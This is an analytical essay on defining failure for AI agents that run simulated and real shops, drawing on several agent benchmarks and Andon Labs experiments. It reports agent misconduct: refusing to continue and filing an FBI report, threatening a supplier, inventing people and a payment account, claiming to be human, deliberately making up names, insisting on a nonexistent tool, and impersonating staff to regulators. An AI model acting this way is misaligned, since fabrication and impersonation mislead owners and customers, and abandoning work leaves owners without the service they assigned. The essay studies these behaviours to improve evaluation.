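SWR = lowest value, over all 30-day periods, of (turns with a tool call) / 60

A single run's SWR lets readers choose their own floor. A run with an SWR of 40% would have failed any floor above 40% and passed any floor below it. But the SWR doesn't show when a run failed, and the paper averages it over three runs, so readers can't tell how many of the three failed.

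| Operator | SWR | Final net assets (thousand yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 100% | 217.6 |
| Script | 100% | 24.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 99.4% | 40.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 66.1% | 52.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 22.2% | 59.5 |
| Kimi K2.6, ReAct | 10.6% | 25.0 |

(ReAct is a minimal loop around the shop's tools, while Hermes adds planning, longer-term memory and the ability to run code.)

The highest earner acted in only about 13 of the 60 turns in its least active month. An activity floor of 50% would fail it but pass the script, which earned less than half as much. Across the 16 combinations, those with more tool calls tended to have higher final assets, but the results varied widely. An agent could also meet the floor without doing anything useful, since a single look-up counts as activity.

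Low activity might still have been a warning sign for Qwen3.7-Max. The share of turns in which it acted fell from 62% to 37% over the four quarters in Hermes, and its higher winter profits faded in spring. Its results also varied widely across three runs, with a standard deviation of 55% of the average, so an owner could not count on the 59,460 yuan. This does not prove that acting more often would have kept profits up.

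*RetailBench* measures follow-up, the share of products the agent acted on that it ordered or repriced again within seven days. This measure is harder to inflate with empty activity. The oracle scored 99%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 73% and GPT-5.5 44%. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro was one of the two models that lasted 180 days and still lost money. Zhang and colleagues offer the measure as a diagnosis and don't claim that poor follow-up caused the losses.

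Activity floors also have to apply to each run separately. In *Vending-Bench*, average tool use falls over time, and Backlund and Petersson attribute much of the decline to runs ending. That average could therefore drop below a floor because fewer agents were still running, even if those agents had not slowed down.

### Investment and slow seasons

A growing business spends money before it earns any, so using a performance floor can wrongly count it as a failure. Fan and colleagues report that 49 of their 90 runs "bottom out in January", which from context appears to refer to cash in the bank. Only ten runs went bankrupt, so at least 39 of the 49 lasted the year. A low cash balance in January was normal for an agent that had just bought its opening stock.

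Drawdown has the same weakness if an owner applies it during the run. Total assets in *E-Commerce Bench* leave out stock, so an agent that spends ¥60,000 of its ¥100,000 capital on excellent goods has a drawdown of 60% that day. The published figures divide by the highest total assets of the entire year, so if the agent later reaches ¥1 million, the same fall counts as only 6%. An owner can't calculate drawdown this way early in the year because the peak isn't known yet.

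Seasons cause another kind of false alarm. Demand in the *MerchantBench* data peaks around the shopping festivals in June and November and drops during the Spring Festival. The human participants' profits peaked in winter. A fixed monthly profit requirement that was reasonable in November could fail a competent agent in February.

Better rules can address many of these objections. A grace period allows for the opening investment, and a longer averaging window smooths out a slow week. To adjust for seasons, the analyst can divide each day's result by a reference shop's result on the same date and set the threshold on that ratio. *MerchantBench*'s script would work well as the reference because it runs on the same calendar. A real shop has no exact counterpart, but its owner could use last year's sales or the marketplace's overall traffic instead, as long as the shop's range of products is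 fairly typical.

These corrections can miss real failures. GPT-5.5's two bankrupt runs ended on day 17, before anyone could have calculated a 30-day average, so a rule that relied on one would never record them as failures. A grace period protects bad investments as well as good ones. The Qwen3.5-Plus run that spent three-fifths of its capital on goods it couldn't sell would have looked much like a run that had bought well, judging by its January bank balance.

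Changing the measure may help more than lengthening the window. *Vending-Bench* counts unsold stock at its wholesale price, which avoids the false alarm but lets an agent hold worthless goods at full value indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues value stock at cost and write it down evenly to zero over its shelf life L. An item that cost c is then worth

v(a) = c × max(0, 1 − a/L)

after a days. Buying stock causes no loss on the day, while stock that doesn't sell becomes a larger loss each week. Applied to that Qwen3.5-Plus run with a shelf life of six months, the formula would have written off about half the value of the January purchases by the middle of April, more than two weeks before the bank balance first went negative.

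## Abandoning the job or getting stuck in a loop

Writing down unsold stock dates a failure closer to the decisions that caused it, but the analyst still has to wait for bad results. The agent's messages and tool calls can show much sooner that it has stopped doing useful work. A shop may take weeks to sell its remaining stock and months to run out of cash, but the log records exactly when the agent last ordered goods or changed a price.

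A failure event based on behaviour is also easier to apply across different businesses. An idle agent's bankruptcy date depends entirely on its starting capital and fixed costs, but giving up counts as failure whether the agent holds $100 or $2,500. The owner also finds out while there is still money to save. In the shortest Claude 3.5 Sonnet run in *Vending-Bench*, the agent gave up with about 95% of its capital left.

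### Rules for detecting the behaviour

An agent abandons the job when it either says it is quitting or just stops acting. It is in an unrecoverable loop when it keeps acting but makes no progress, and would not return to useful work without help. These behaviours look different in a log, so the analyst needs a separate rule for each. In the rules below, k is a number of turns (replies by the agent) that the analyst chooses in advance.

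| Behaviour | Rule | Onset | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared abandonment | The agent says that it has quit or closed the business, then does nothing useful for k turns | The declaration | k turns later |
| Silent inactivity | The agent calls no tool for k turns in a row | First silent turn | Turn k of the silence |
| Busy repetition | The agent keeps calling tools for k turns, but does nothing useful with them | First such turn | Turn k of the activity |

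A program can detect silent inactivity by counting. For the other two rules, the analyst has to list the actions that count as useful, such as ordering stock, filling the machine, changing a price or collecting cash. Waiting for the next day is hard to classify because it achieves nothing in an empty shop but is the right choice when the machine is full and the next delivery is on its way.

Recognising a declaration also takes some judgement. In one *Vending-Bench* run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote at message 1,729 that it was down to its last few dollars and hoping for a miracle, although it had about half its starting balance. Backlund and Petersson describe this as giving up. But in the same message the agent says it is still tracking its inventory and trying to sell large items, so under the rule above it hasn't yet declared anything.

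*DeLoop* (2026), which trains agents to escape loops, uses a stricter definition, counting a loop whenever the agent repeats a tool call and gets the same result. This needs no judgement, so a program can check it easily, but it will miss an agent that sends the same pointless email every morning in different words.

The rules count turns rather than days because the clock in *Vending-Bench* stops when the agent stops using its tools. Under a rule that required ten days without tool use, an agent that quit there would never count as having failed.

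### The run that ended with a report to the FBI

The 18-day Claude 3.5 Sonnet run is the clearest case of declared abandonment. The agent misread a delivery notice and then couldn't fill the machine. It also got the bankruptcy rule wrong, expecting the simulation to end after ten days without a sale rather than after ten unpaid fees.

| Message | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 190 | Searched the web for emergency contacts for a vending machine failure |
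| 193 | Emailed an executive team, asking it to prevent the collapse of the business |
| 245 | Sent a final notice that the business was about to close |
| 311 | Complained that the $2 daily fee had continued after the closure |
| 359 | Reported the fee to the FBI as an automated financial crime |
| 391 | Refused to continue, on the grounds that the business was dead |
| 411 | Wrote a mock crime report listing $24 stolen and $476 "under attack" |
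| 471 | Wrote a description of its own silence |
| 1,076 | Sent an empty reply, after which the run ended |

The $476 in the mock crime report is also the lowest final net worth that Backlund and Petersson list for this model. The balance therefore seems not to have changed during the last 665 messages, which is what one would expect if the agent had stopped using tools and the clock had stopped with it. (The $24 is twelve daily fees, although the run covered about 18 days. The paper doesn't explain the difference.)

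Under a bankruptcy rule, none of this would count as failure. Net worth is no better a guide, because four of the nine models in the study finished with less than $476 on average. By net worth, an agent that sold nothing and reported its own running costs to the FBI did better than a typical GPT-4o run.

The behavioural rules all detect the collapse but place its onset at different points. A rule based on the agent's declaration of closure places it at message 245. The agent kept using its email tool for more than a hundred messages after that, so a rule based on silence places the onset shortly before message 390, when the program first had to remind the agent to use its tools. Counting the search for emergency contacts as useless activity moves the onset back to message 190 or earlier. The three points fall within about 200 messages of each other in a run of more than 1,000, a small spread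 compared with the eight months that the remaining cash would have lasted.

### Loops without a declaration

The other well-documented collapses in *Vending-Bench* also involve models from 2024 and early 2025, so they don't show how often current agents fail, but they illustrate where each rule stops working.

In its lowest-scoring run, o3-mini lost the ability to call tools. At message 758 it wrote that it would advance the simulation to the next day, but in an ordinary sentence instead of the format that the program could execute. The program reminded it to use its tools, and it wrote nearly the same sentence again. This went on for about 1,300 messages, until the run reached the 2,000-message cap. The agent never said it was quitting, and someone skimming its replies might have thought it was working. Counting tool calls detects this failure immediately, but applying the definition in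 *DeLoop* does not, because the agent never made a call that it could repeat. The model's lowest final net worth was $369, so this business was solvent too.

Claude 3.5 Haiku failed in the opposite way, by using its tools constantly. It emailed a supplier every day, accusing him of taking $272.50 and sending nothing. It first gave him 30 days' notice of legal action and eventually reduced this to one second. After 77 days it demanded $30,926.50 in compensation, and when it had counted 124 days the claim had reached $54,520.50. Only the rule based on useful actions would detect this loop. A count of tool calls would show a busy agent, and a search for identical calls would probably find few because the threats kept changing.

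Haiku kept using tools, so the days passed and it was charged the fee each day. After the order it had $227.50, enough to pay the fee for 113 days. If it bought nothing else, a bankruptcy rule could not have counted the run as a failure before about day 123.

Some unproductive activity doesn't repeat. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's second-shortest run, the agent hadn't understood how to stock the machine, but it blamed poor sales on the location. It looked into permits for a new site, tried to get a tax identification number and set up meetings with vendors. Each step would have been reasonable if the location had been the problem, so an analyst has to know why sales were poor before calling this a loop.

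Waiting is hard to classify for a similar reason. In the test without a daily fee, GPT-4o mini kept asking for the next day. Every request was a valid tool call, so a rule based on silence would miss the problem, while a rule based on useful actions would detect it after k turns. But during o3-mini's most valuable run, the agent also went through periods of only waiting, without restocking or emailing suppliers. With a small k, the same rule would count that run as a failure.

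### Abandonment and loops in 2026

None of the 18 newer models in *E-Commerce Bench* appears to have quit the way Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. The program ends a run after three turns without a tool call, but Fan and colleagues report that all 90 runs ended in bankruptcy or continued to the end of the calendar year.

Some agents did abandon part of the job. An order in this simulation lapses if the agent doesn't ship it within two days. Fan and colleagues count 46 lapsed orders in the first two weeks of the year and 115 in the last two, including seven that the program itself cancelled when it closed the books. They attribute the later lapses mainly to agents that stopped shipping while their stores were still selling, which happened in 11 runs by eight models. This cost little, but in a business with no end date, an agent that stopped shipping would soon be in serious trouble.

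Repetition was far more common, and mostly harmless. Of 2,180 searches for products and suppliers, 746 repeated an earlier one in the same run. Every model repeated some searches, and 76 of the 90 runs had at least one repeat. If a single repeat counted as failure, 84% of runs would have failed, compared with 11% under the bankruptcy rule. But the repeats took an average of only 83 minutes in a working year of 219,000 minutes. Some were sensible, because the list of suppliers changes when one of them goes out of business.

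Running a shop competently is repetitive. About 70% of Claude Opus 4.7's tool calls either shipped orders or moved to the next day, and it finished the year with ¥259,000 on average, more than two and a half times its starting capital. In *YC-Bench*, Gemini 3 Flash issued the same four commands every turn and nearly doubled its money. An analyst therefore has to check whether the business changes between repetitions, because shipping today's orders looks the same in the log as shipping yesterday's but brings in new revenue.

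Silent spells are common among the 2026 models in *MerchantBench*. Shi and colleagues report a Sustained Window Rate, the share of turns in which an agent acts during its least active 30 days. An agent that acts in fewer than 20 of the 60 turns in that period, or 33.3%, must have been silent for at least three turns in a row. Seven of the 16 combinations of model and framework averaged less than 33.3%, so each must have had at least one run with such a spell. Kimi K2.6 in the ReAct framework averaged 10.6%, so at least one of its runs must have had a silent spell of at least eight turns, or four days.

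A rule that ended a run after three silent turns would have stopped at least one by Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, the highest earner of the 16. Silence does little harm in this simulation because customers' orders go to the supplier automatically. In *E-Commerce Bench*, four silent days would let orders lapse. A reasonable limit on silence depends on how quickly neglect does damage, so an analyst can't copy it from one business to another.

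Some evidence also comes from a real open-ended role. Andon Labs had four models run internet radio stations for about five months, according to a Business Insider article shared by the SWLing Post (2026). Claude tried to quit because it considered round-the-clock broadcasting unethical. Android Authority's *Gemini, Claude, and ChatGPT were asked to run a radio station* (2026) instead attributes the attempt to concerns about burnout. An attempt to quit would count as abandonment only if the agent also stopped running the station.

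The blog Random Chaos reports that after Gemini's station switched to Gemini 3 Flash, the presenter got stuck in a loop, using the same catchphrase 229 times a day for 84 days. These figures come from a secondary source and need confirmation. If they are right, the station stayed on air throughout, so whether it failed depends on what the owner wanted from it. A newer model then took over, so nobody can know whether Gemini 3 Flash would have stopped using the phrase on its own.

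Small models still loop often on short tasks. *DeLoop* reports a loop rate of 57.3% for Qwen3-8B in the CodeGym training environment. Penalizing loops during training cut this to 15.0%, and the paper's own method cut it to 6.1%. The agent still looped when it received summaries designed to preserve its past actions, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3-8B is much weaker than the models that run the simulated shops, so its loop rate is not an estimate of theirs.

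### How long to wait before calling it failure

Calling a run unrecoverable is a prediction, and one *Vending-Bench* run shows how easily it can be wrong. At message 245, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed and that it could not continue. Around message 970, it was begging for something to do and offering to search for cat videos. By message 1,002, it had begun to narrate its despair in the third person, and as part of this story it checked its inbox. Near message 1,081, it noticed the date on a delivery email and realised that the goods had arrived after it tried to restock. It then had the machine filled and made some sales.

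The agent had been out of action for 836 messages. Almost any analyst reading the log at message 600 would have called the collapse permanent.

A longer waiting window avoids this mistake but delays the answer. Suppose 100 runs stall, of which 40 never resume and the other 60 each have a 10% chance of resuming at every turn.

| Window | Temporary stalls counted as failures | Share of recorded failures that are permanent |
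|---|---|---|
| 3 turns | 44 | 48% |
| 10 turns | 21 | 66% |
| 30 turns | 3 | 94% |

With a three-turn window, about half of the recorded failures would have resolved themselves. A 30-turn window removes nearly all of these false failures, but the owner of a permanently stalled shop finds out 27 turns later. In practice, nobody knows the 40% or the 10% in advance. An analyst would have to estimate them from runs that were allowed to continue.

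If the window is very long, a run can end before the window does. The window would have to be longer than 836 messages to avoid counting the Gemini run as a failure, but the FBI run, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended 831 messages after its closure notice. The analyst could not then confirm the FBI run as a failure and would have to treat it as censored.

Such a window would also distort the hazard rate. In a run capped at 2,000 messages, the analyst could never confirm a stall that began after about message 1,160. If the survival curve uses onset dates, failures would seem to disappear in the last two-fifths of the run. If it uses confirmation dates, no failure could appear in the first 836 messages. The window should be short relative to the run, even though some temporary stalls will then count as failures. The analyst can report how many of the runs counted as failures later resumed, which is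 more informative than a single rate.

### Restarting from a saved point

In a simulation, an experimenter can estimate the chance of recovery directly. When the rule confirms a failure, the program saves everything, including the state of the shop, the agent's recent history and its notes. The experimenter then starts n copies from that point and counts how many return to useful work within a fixed number of turns. The copies will diverge because language models generate text partly at random.

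If x of the n copies recover, the estimated chance of recovery is x/n. If none do, the experimenter can still set an upper limit. The highest recovery chance p that is compatible with n failures in a row, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If none of 20 copies of a stuck agent recovers, the 95% upper bound on the chance of recovery is about 14%. Showing that the chance is below 10% takes 29 copies with no recovery, and showing that it is below 5% takes 59. "Unrecoverable" can then be defined in a testable way, for example as a recovery chance below 10% within 200 messages.

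Running twenty copies for 200 messages each takes 4,000 messages, or roughly 50 million tokens, which is only as much as two full *Vending-Bench* runs. But 200 messages may be too few. Gemini 2.0 Flash needed 836 to recover, and copies that took as long would all have counted as unrecoverable.

*E-Commerce Bench* suits this method well because its market involves little chance. If one copy recovers and another doesn't, the difference comes almost entirely from the agent, apart from small variations such as the delivery times suppliers advertise. In *Vending-Bench*, sales include random noise and suppliers' replies vary, so a copy might recover because it happened to get a clearer email.

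Restarting a run from earlier points shows when it went wrong. If most copies restarted from message 150 do well and hardly any from message 250 do, something in those hundred messages caused the failure, perhaps an email that the agent kept rereading. This method doesn't work for a real shop, because the owner can't return its customers and suppliers to an earlier state.

### Prompts and stopping rules

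An agent counts as stuck in a loop only if it would not recover unaided, but most agents get some help from the program that runs them. Whenever a *Vending-Bench* agent replies without calling a tool, the program sends a one-line instruction telling it to continue its mission. Gemini 2.0 Flash was still receiving these instructions more than 700 messages after it declared failure. Without them, it would have had nothing to reply to, and the run would have ended as an abandonment.

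The same reminder did not help o3-mini, which was trying to use its tools but had the format wrong. A message showing the correct format might have fixed the problem in one turn. Whether an agent can recover from a loop therefore depends on the surrounding program as well as the model, and two analysts who use different reminders could get different failure rates for the same agent.

*E-Commerce Bench* also warns idle agents, but its three-turn limit gives them little time to respond. Under that rule, the Gemini run would probably have ended soon after message 245, and nobody would have learned that it could recover. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet run would have ended at around message 400, saving more than 600 messages of testing. The rule also makes the failure final, as bankruptcy does, so the analyst never has to decide how to treat a later recovery. But an agent can satisfy the rule indefinitely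 by checking its bank balance every third turn.

An open-ended role needs some kind of limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a study of endless loops in agent software, describes the normal cycle as one that runs until the agent completes its task or reaches a limit. Without an effective limit, the agent can keep calling models and tools forever. A shop has no task to complete, so only a limit can end the cycle. *E-Commerce Bench* limits idle turns and also caps each run at 4,000 turns overall. A run stopped for idleness has failed, while a run that reaches the overall cap has used up its testing budget and is censored. The longest run took 3,599 turns, so the overall cap never applied.

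### When closing the business is right

An agent that closes a losing business may be doing what its owner would want. The Qwen3.5-Plus run that went bankrupt in May still had total assets of ¥19,198 on 1 April, and closing the business then might have preserved some of that for the owner.

The agent could have closed all four stores, scrapped the stock for 10% of the purchase price, and opened one store of the cheapest kind, leaving it empty, to avoid the charge for having none. After the opening fee and 275 days of running costs, it would have finished the year with about ¥2,200 plus whatever the scrap brought in. Instead it carried on into May and ended with total assets of −¥1,346. A rule that treats any closure as abandonment would count closing the stores as a failure, even though it was the better decision, and might record that failure more than a month before it recorded one for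 carrying on.

An analyst can tell a justified closure from abandonment by checking what the agent knew and what it did next. Its figures for cash, stock and outstanding orders should be correct. Given the information available that day, continuing should have looked worse than closing, whatever happened to the market afterwards. The agent should also have wound the business down properly by shipping paid orders, moving the remaining money to the bank and telling the owner. An agent that stops replying fails this last test even if the business was hopeless.

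A justified closure still ends the run, so the analyst has to record it. Statisticians call it a competing event, meaning one that prevents the failure from being observed. Treating it as ordinary censoring would overstate the survival rate, because the shops that agents close are probably the ones doing badly. It is safer to report closures and failures as separate outcomes.

The Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent would have failed every part of this check. It sent formal notices and gave reasons, but its goods were on their way, it had $476 in cash, and waiting for the delivery would have cost $2 a day.

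## Acting on a false belief about the business

The Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent gave up on a business that had nothing wrong with it. It believed its goods had already arrived when they were still on their way, and that mistake led to everything it did afterward, up to its report to the FBI. An analyst who counts abandonment as the failure would date it to the closure notice, while one who counts the false belief would date it to the morning the agent misread the delivery.

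The main argument for dating failure from the false belief is that the other candidate events often result from one. Backlund and Petersson found that the models in *Vending-Bench* usually got into trouble by misjudging whether an order had arrived, though they then reacted in very different ways. The empty machine, the pointless emails and the unpaid fees all come later, when the owner has less time to help. The date of a false belief, like that of an abandonment, also doesn't depend on the agent's starting cash.

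Evidence from other kinds of work also suggests that the damaging mistake comes early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs, mostly on question-answering tasks, back to the earliest mistake that led to the failure. In the larger of its two collections of runs, that mistake typically came 18% of the way through. In 37 of 88 runs, it came before the step that human annotators had picked as decisive. But a language model did the tracing, and the study didn't check whether people would agree with it. The study also includes no successful runs, so it can't show how often agents make such mistakes and still succeed. The largest group of mistakes, 42%, were bad decisions by agents that had adequate information, rather than false beliefs.

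### Misread deliveries, rules and balances

An order in *Vending-Bench* produces two emails. The first confirms the order and gives an expected arrival date, and the second tells the agent that the goods are in storage. The agent starts its day in the morning, but a delivery due that day may come later. Most of the collapses that Backlund and Petersson describe began in the same way:

1. On the expected date, the agent assumes that the goods have arrived.
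2. It tells the second agent, which does the physical work, to fill the machine.
3. The second agent reports an error, because the goods aren't in storage.
4. The agent keeps its belief about the delivery and invents a larger problem to explain the error, such as a system failure.

The assumption in step 1 is a small, understandable mistake, and the error in step 3 is enough to correct it. A person would wait for the second email or check storage again that afternoon. Step 4 causes the damage. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the agent that threatened its supplier for months, made the opposite mistake because it checked storage only once, before its goods arrived.

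The Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent was also wrong about the rules. It believed that ten days without a sale would end the business, so it treated an ordinary wait for a delivery as an emergency. In its closure notice, the agent gave the business less than 24 hours, although the business had enough cash to pay the fee for about eight months. The continued charges after the deadline were good evidence that the business was still open, but the agent interpreted them as theft.

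*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), which classifies the ways agents fail on long tasks, calls the same pattern a "false assumption". An agent commits to a premise early, reuses it over many steps, and then treats later results as confirmation.

Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it had about $250, enough for roughly four months of fees. One call to the balance tool would have shown the correct amount. The agent probably also had close to $200 in stock or uncollected takings, since no run by this model finished with a net worth below $439.

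Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main cause of these collapses. Once its memory fills up, an agent sees only the latest part of its history. But across nine models, the average day sales stopped had almost no correlation (0.17) with the average day the memory filled up.

### When a false belief should count

An agent running a shop gets many things wrong, and most of them don't matter. A false belief should count as failure only if it meets three conditions.

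| Condition | How to check it | Example: the misread delivery |
|---|---|---|
| It concerns a fact the business depends on | Compare it with the simulation's record of stock, money, orders or rules | The record shows the goods in transit |
| It guides action | Find an action that makes sense only if the belief is true | The agent orders a restock |
| It persists after contrary evidence was available | Count the turns between the first contrary evidence and the first action that takes account of it | After the error, the agent writes to a support team instead of checking storage |

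The onset date is the date of the agent's first action that relies on the false belief. The confirmation date is when the agent has held that belief, despite the contrary evidence, for a number of turns the analyst chose in advance.

Persistence matters because an agent can be wrong without being at fault. *Beyond Memory* (2026), which proposes a way for agents to keep track of their situation, defines a belief state as the probability of each possible state s of the world at time t, given the history of what the agent has seen and done:

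b(s, t) = Pr(the state at time t is s | history up to time t)

An agent whose beliefs match this probability has done all it can, even if the less likely state turns out to be true. In *MerchantBench*, by Shi and colleagues, the simulation determines at purchase whether a customer will later get a refund, but hides this until the refund happens. If a refund is coming, an agent that expects to keep the money is wrong from the start but cannot know it.

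Deciding when evidence became available also takes care. At the start of each new day in *E-Commerce Bench*, the agent receives only the news, the time, a warning about its token use and, if its bank balance won't cover the day's costs, a reminder of that. To learn anything more precise, it has to make a tool call, which uses part of its working day, though checking its balance takes only ten minutes. The program also deletes the oldest part of the agent's history whenever the history gets too long, so the agent may have read a crucial fact that it can no longer see. Fan and colleagues count 1,495 such deletions in 90 runs.

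A workable rule is to treat evidence as available if it is in the model's current context, or if something has gone wrong that a single look-up would explain. An agent that doesn't check its storage on an ordinary morning has done nothing wrong, but it is at fault if it still doesn't check after a restock fails.

Agents often fail to act on evidence that they are mistaken. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and found that in 68 of them, evidence contradicted the agent's mistake before the failure. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on unchanged. These figures probably overstate the problem, because agents that corrected their mistakes in time would often have succeeded, and the sample excludes successful runs.

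### Stated beliefs and acted-on beliefs

The analyst also has to work out what the agent believes. Song and Cai (2026), in *World Model Science*, use one fixed procedure to infer from the log what state of affairs the agent's behaviour implies, and another to get the true state from the simulator or database. If z(k, t) and z*(k, t) are the implied and true values of item k at step t, and w(k) is the weight given to that item, the error is

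e(t) = √( Σ w(k) × (z(k, t) − z*(k, t))² )

with the sum taken over all items. Song and Cai fix a threshold in advance and measure how long the error stays above it. In a shop, the items could be stock, cash and outstanding orders, with more weight on the ones that would do more damage if the agent got them wrong. An instruction to fill the machine, for example, implies that there are goods in storage.

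Evaluators have to infer an agent's beliefs from its actions because its statements can be a poor guide to what it relies on. In *Vending-Bench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries of its stock and sales but never read them back, so a wrong figure there might have had no effect. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the reverse mismatch in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, where they had a small model, gpt-oss-20b, navigate a grid of walls and doors. In three failures that they examined, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and chose that direction anyway. A shop agent might likewise know that its goods are in storage and still fail to use them.

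Stronger models may act more consistently with the beliefs they state. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, gave models medical cases and asked, in separate conversations, for the probability of a diagnosis and for a decision. The decisions contained information about the true diagnosis beyond the stated probabilities, so the probabilities did not sum up everything the models knew. For the strongest models, the decisions added only a little. The study tested single decisions rather than months of running a business.

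In a simulation, an analyst can save the run and ask a copy of the agent how many units are in storage. Asking the original agent might prompt it to go and check. The analyst can ask the copy in several ways to see whether its answer is stable, as *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) does to separate lying from ignorance. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter test, in which a single number representing the belief should predict a model's responses to many different prompts. If the copy gives the right figure and the original still acts on the wrong one, giving the agent better information is unlikely to help.

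### False claims in real shops

In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. By Anthropic's account, on 31 March Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee there told it that no such person existed, it threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional address of the Simpsons.

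The next morning, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees pointed out that a language model can't do this, and it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting, which never took place, where security staff explained that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as a joke. Claudius then went back to running the shop normally.

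Claudius's claim to be a person meets all three conditions, at least if the analyst allows no more than a few hours for correction. The claim concerned who would deliver the goods, Claudius acted on it by making promises and trying to email security, and it kept the belief through several attempts to correct it. The episode ended when Claudius adopted another false belief, about the meeting, so an analyst who waited for its beliefs to become true would have recorded the shop as still failing after it had returned to work.

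A less peculiar error was probably worse for business. For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that it had made up. (Some of its other false beliefs came from the experimenters, who had told it that it was using email when it was using Slack. An analyst shouldn't count those against the agent.)

Luna, the agent that manages the Andon Market shop in San Francisco, also made a false claim about Venmo. When an employee who had forgotten her credit card asked for a small advance on her pay, Luna immediately offered to send the money by Venmo, although it had no account. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* retells the story from a New York Times report. The false belief would have affected a payment, but a single message can't show that it persisted.

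The OECD's register of AI incidents describes Luna's false statements as lies in the headline of its entry, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026). Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), which covers seven vending machines run by agents in company offices, warns, however, that deception is hard to tell from hallucination and forgetfulness. One of its cases is clear because the log includes the agent's reasoning. After gpt-oss-20b had invented a pricing team, a member of Andon Labs asked for the names. The model wrote in its reasoning that it had no names to give and then made up four, so this false statement did not come from a false belief.

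GPT-5's case is harder to classify. GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled an Amazon shopping cart, gave the tool's name and inputs, and stood by the claim when told that Andon Labs might replace the model. Comparing the agents' statements with the facts would catch both agents, but it would not show whether GPT-5 was mistaken or lying.

### How many errors to tolerate

The most practical objection to counting every action on a false belief as failure is that small errors are so common that nearly every run would fail within days. Suppose an agent relies on 20 facts a day and gets each one right 99.5% of the time. If errors are independent, the chance of a week without an error is 0.995^140, or about 50%. Failure becomes much rarer if only persistent, serious errors count. In the table, one error in ten persists, and one in ten of those is serious.

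| What counts as failure | Survive 7 days | Survive 30 days | Survive 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any false belief | 50% | 5% | below 1% |
| One that persists | 93% | 74% | 3% |
| One that persists and is serious | 99% | 97% | 69% |

These limits answer the objection, but the same agent's one-year survival rate is almost zero or 69%, depending on where the analyst sets them. The analyst should therefore choose the limits before looking at the results and report the rate under more than one setting.

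Real errors also tend to come in clusters. Song and Cai found that errors in customer-service tasks for a simulated retailer clustered more than independent errors would. For the same total number of errors, clustering leaves more runs without any, so the survival rates in the table are probably too low.

The simplest way to define severity is to set a limit on how much money the business would lose if the agent kept acting on the false belief for another week. A stock count that is wrong by two cans would fall below the limit, while an invented payment account would count as a failure immediately.

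### A warning sign or the failure itself

Even serious and persistent false beliefs don't always ruin a business. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed, but more than 800 messages later it noticed the date on a delivery email and recovered. In the most profitable *Vending-Bench* run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept ordering new products when the machine ran low instead of using the goods it had in storage. It may have lost track of those goods or just failed to use them, but a strict rule could have counted the run as a failure in either case.

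Such cases support treating a false belief as a predictor of failure. The analyst would define failure as some other event, such as a lasting stop in sales, and measure how much a false belief raises the risk of it. Suppose 100 shops are still trading on day 30, and 40 of their agents hold a persistent false belief. Over the next three months, 24 of those 40 shops stop selling for good, as do 6 of the other 60. The risk is 60% for shops whose agents hold a false belief and 10% for the rest, which would justify a prompt check by the owner. But counting the false belief itself as failure would record 16 failures in shops that went on trading and miss 6 shops that stopped selling.

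The comparison should start on a fixed day and count only failures after that day. Otherwise, agents that last longer have more time to form false beliefs, which would make the beliefs look less dangerous than they are. The experimenter also has to let runs continue after a false belief appears, or there will be nothing to compare.

There is little evidence so far on how well false beliefs predict failure, and none of it comes from business simulations. In the retail customer-service tasks, Song and Cai used early signs of trouble in an agent's understanding of the task to predict later failure. Using these signs to tell a run that failed from one that didn't would work about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Task difficulty predicted failure about as well. In a simulated household, agents left incorrect states quickly but often left correct ones too.

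An experimenter could test whether a false belief is sustaining a collapse by restarting copies of the run and giving half of them the correct fact. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, would be told that its goods were in storage. If only the corrected copies recovered, the belief was sustaining the collapse, and the owner could have ended it with one message. Going back to an earlier point without correcting the agent might not help. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 of their 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, so the agent would probably have repeated the mistake.

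Acting on a false belief can do harm right away. When Claudius told customers to pay into an account it had invented, any payment they tried to make was at risk, whatever happened to the shop later. An owner could list in advance the facts where this matters most, such as payment details and safety records, and count any action based on a false version of them as a failure. The owner could treat other false beliefs as a reason to check on the agent.

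## The owner's decision to replace the agent or close the business

In a real business, the most natural failure event may be the owner checking on the agent and deciding not to keep it. The agent has the job only because the owner assigned it, so on this view it has failed when the owner takes the job away, either by closing the business or by putting someone or something else in charge.

An owner can also judge conduct that doesn't affect the bank balance. Mona, an agent that runs a café in Stockholm, impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). The café was selling well at the time, so neither a bankruptcy test nor a performance floor would have counted the emails as a failure, but many employers would dismiss a manager for sending them. Defining failure by the owner's decision also works for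 roles that earn no money, and the analyst doesn't have to choose a threshold or an averaging window.

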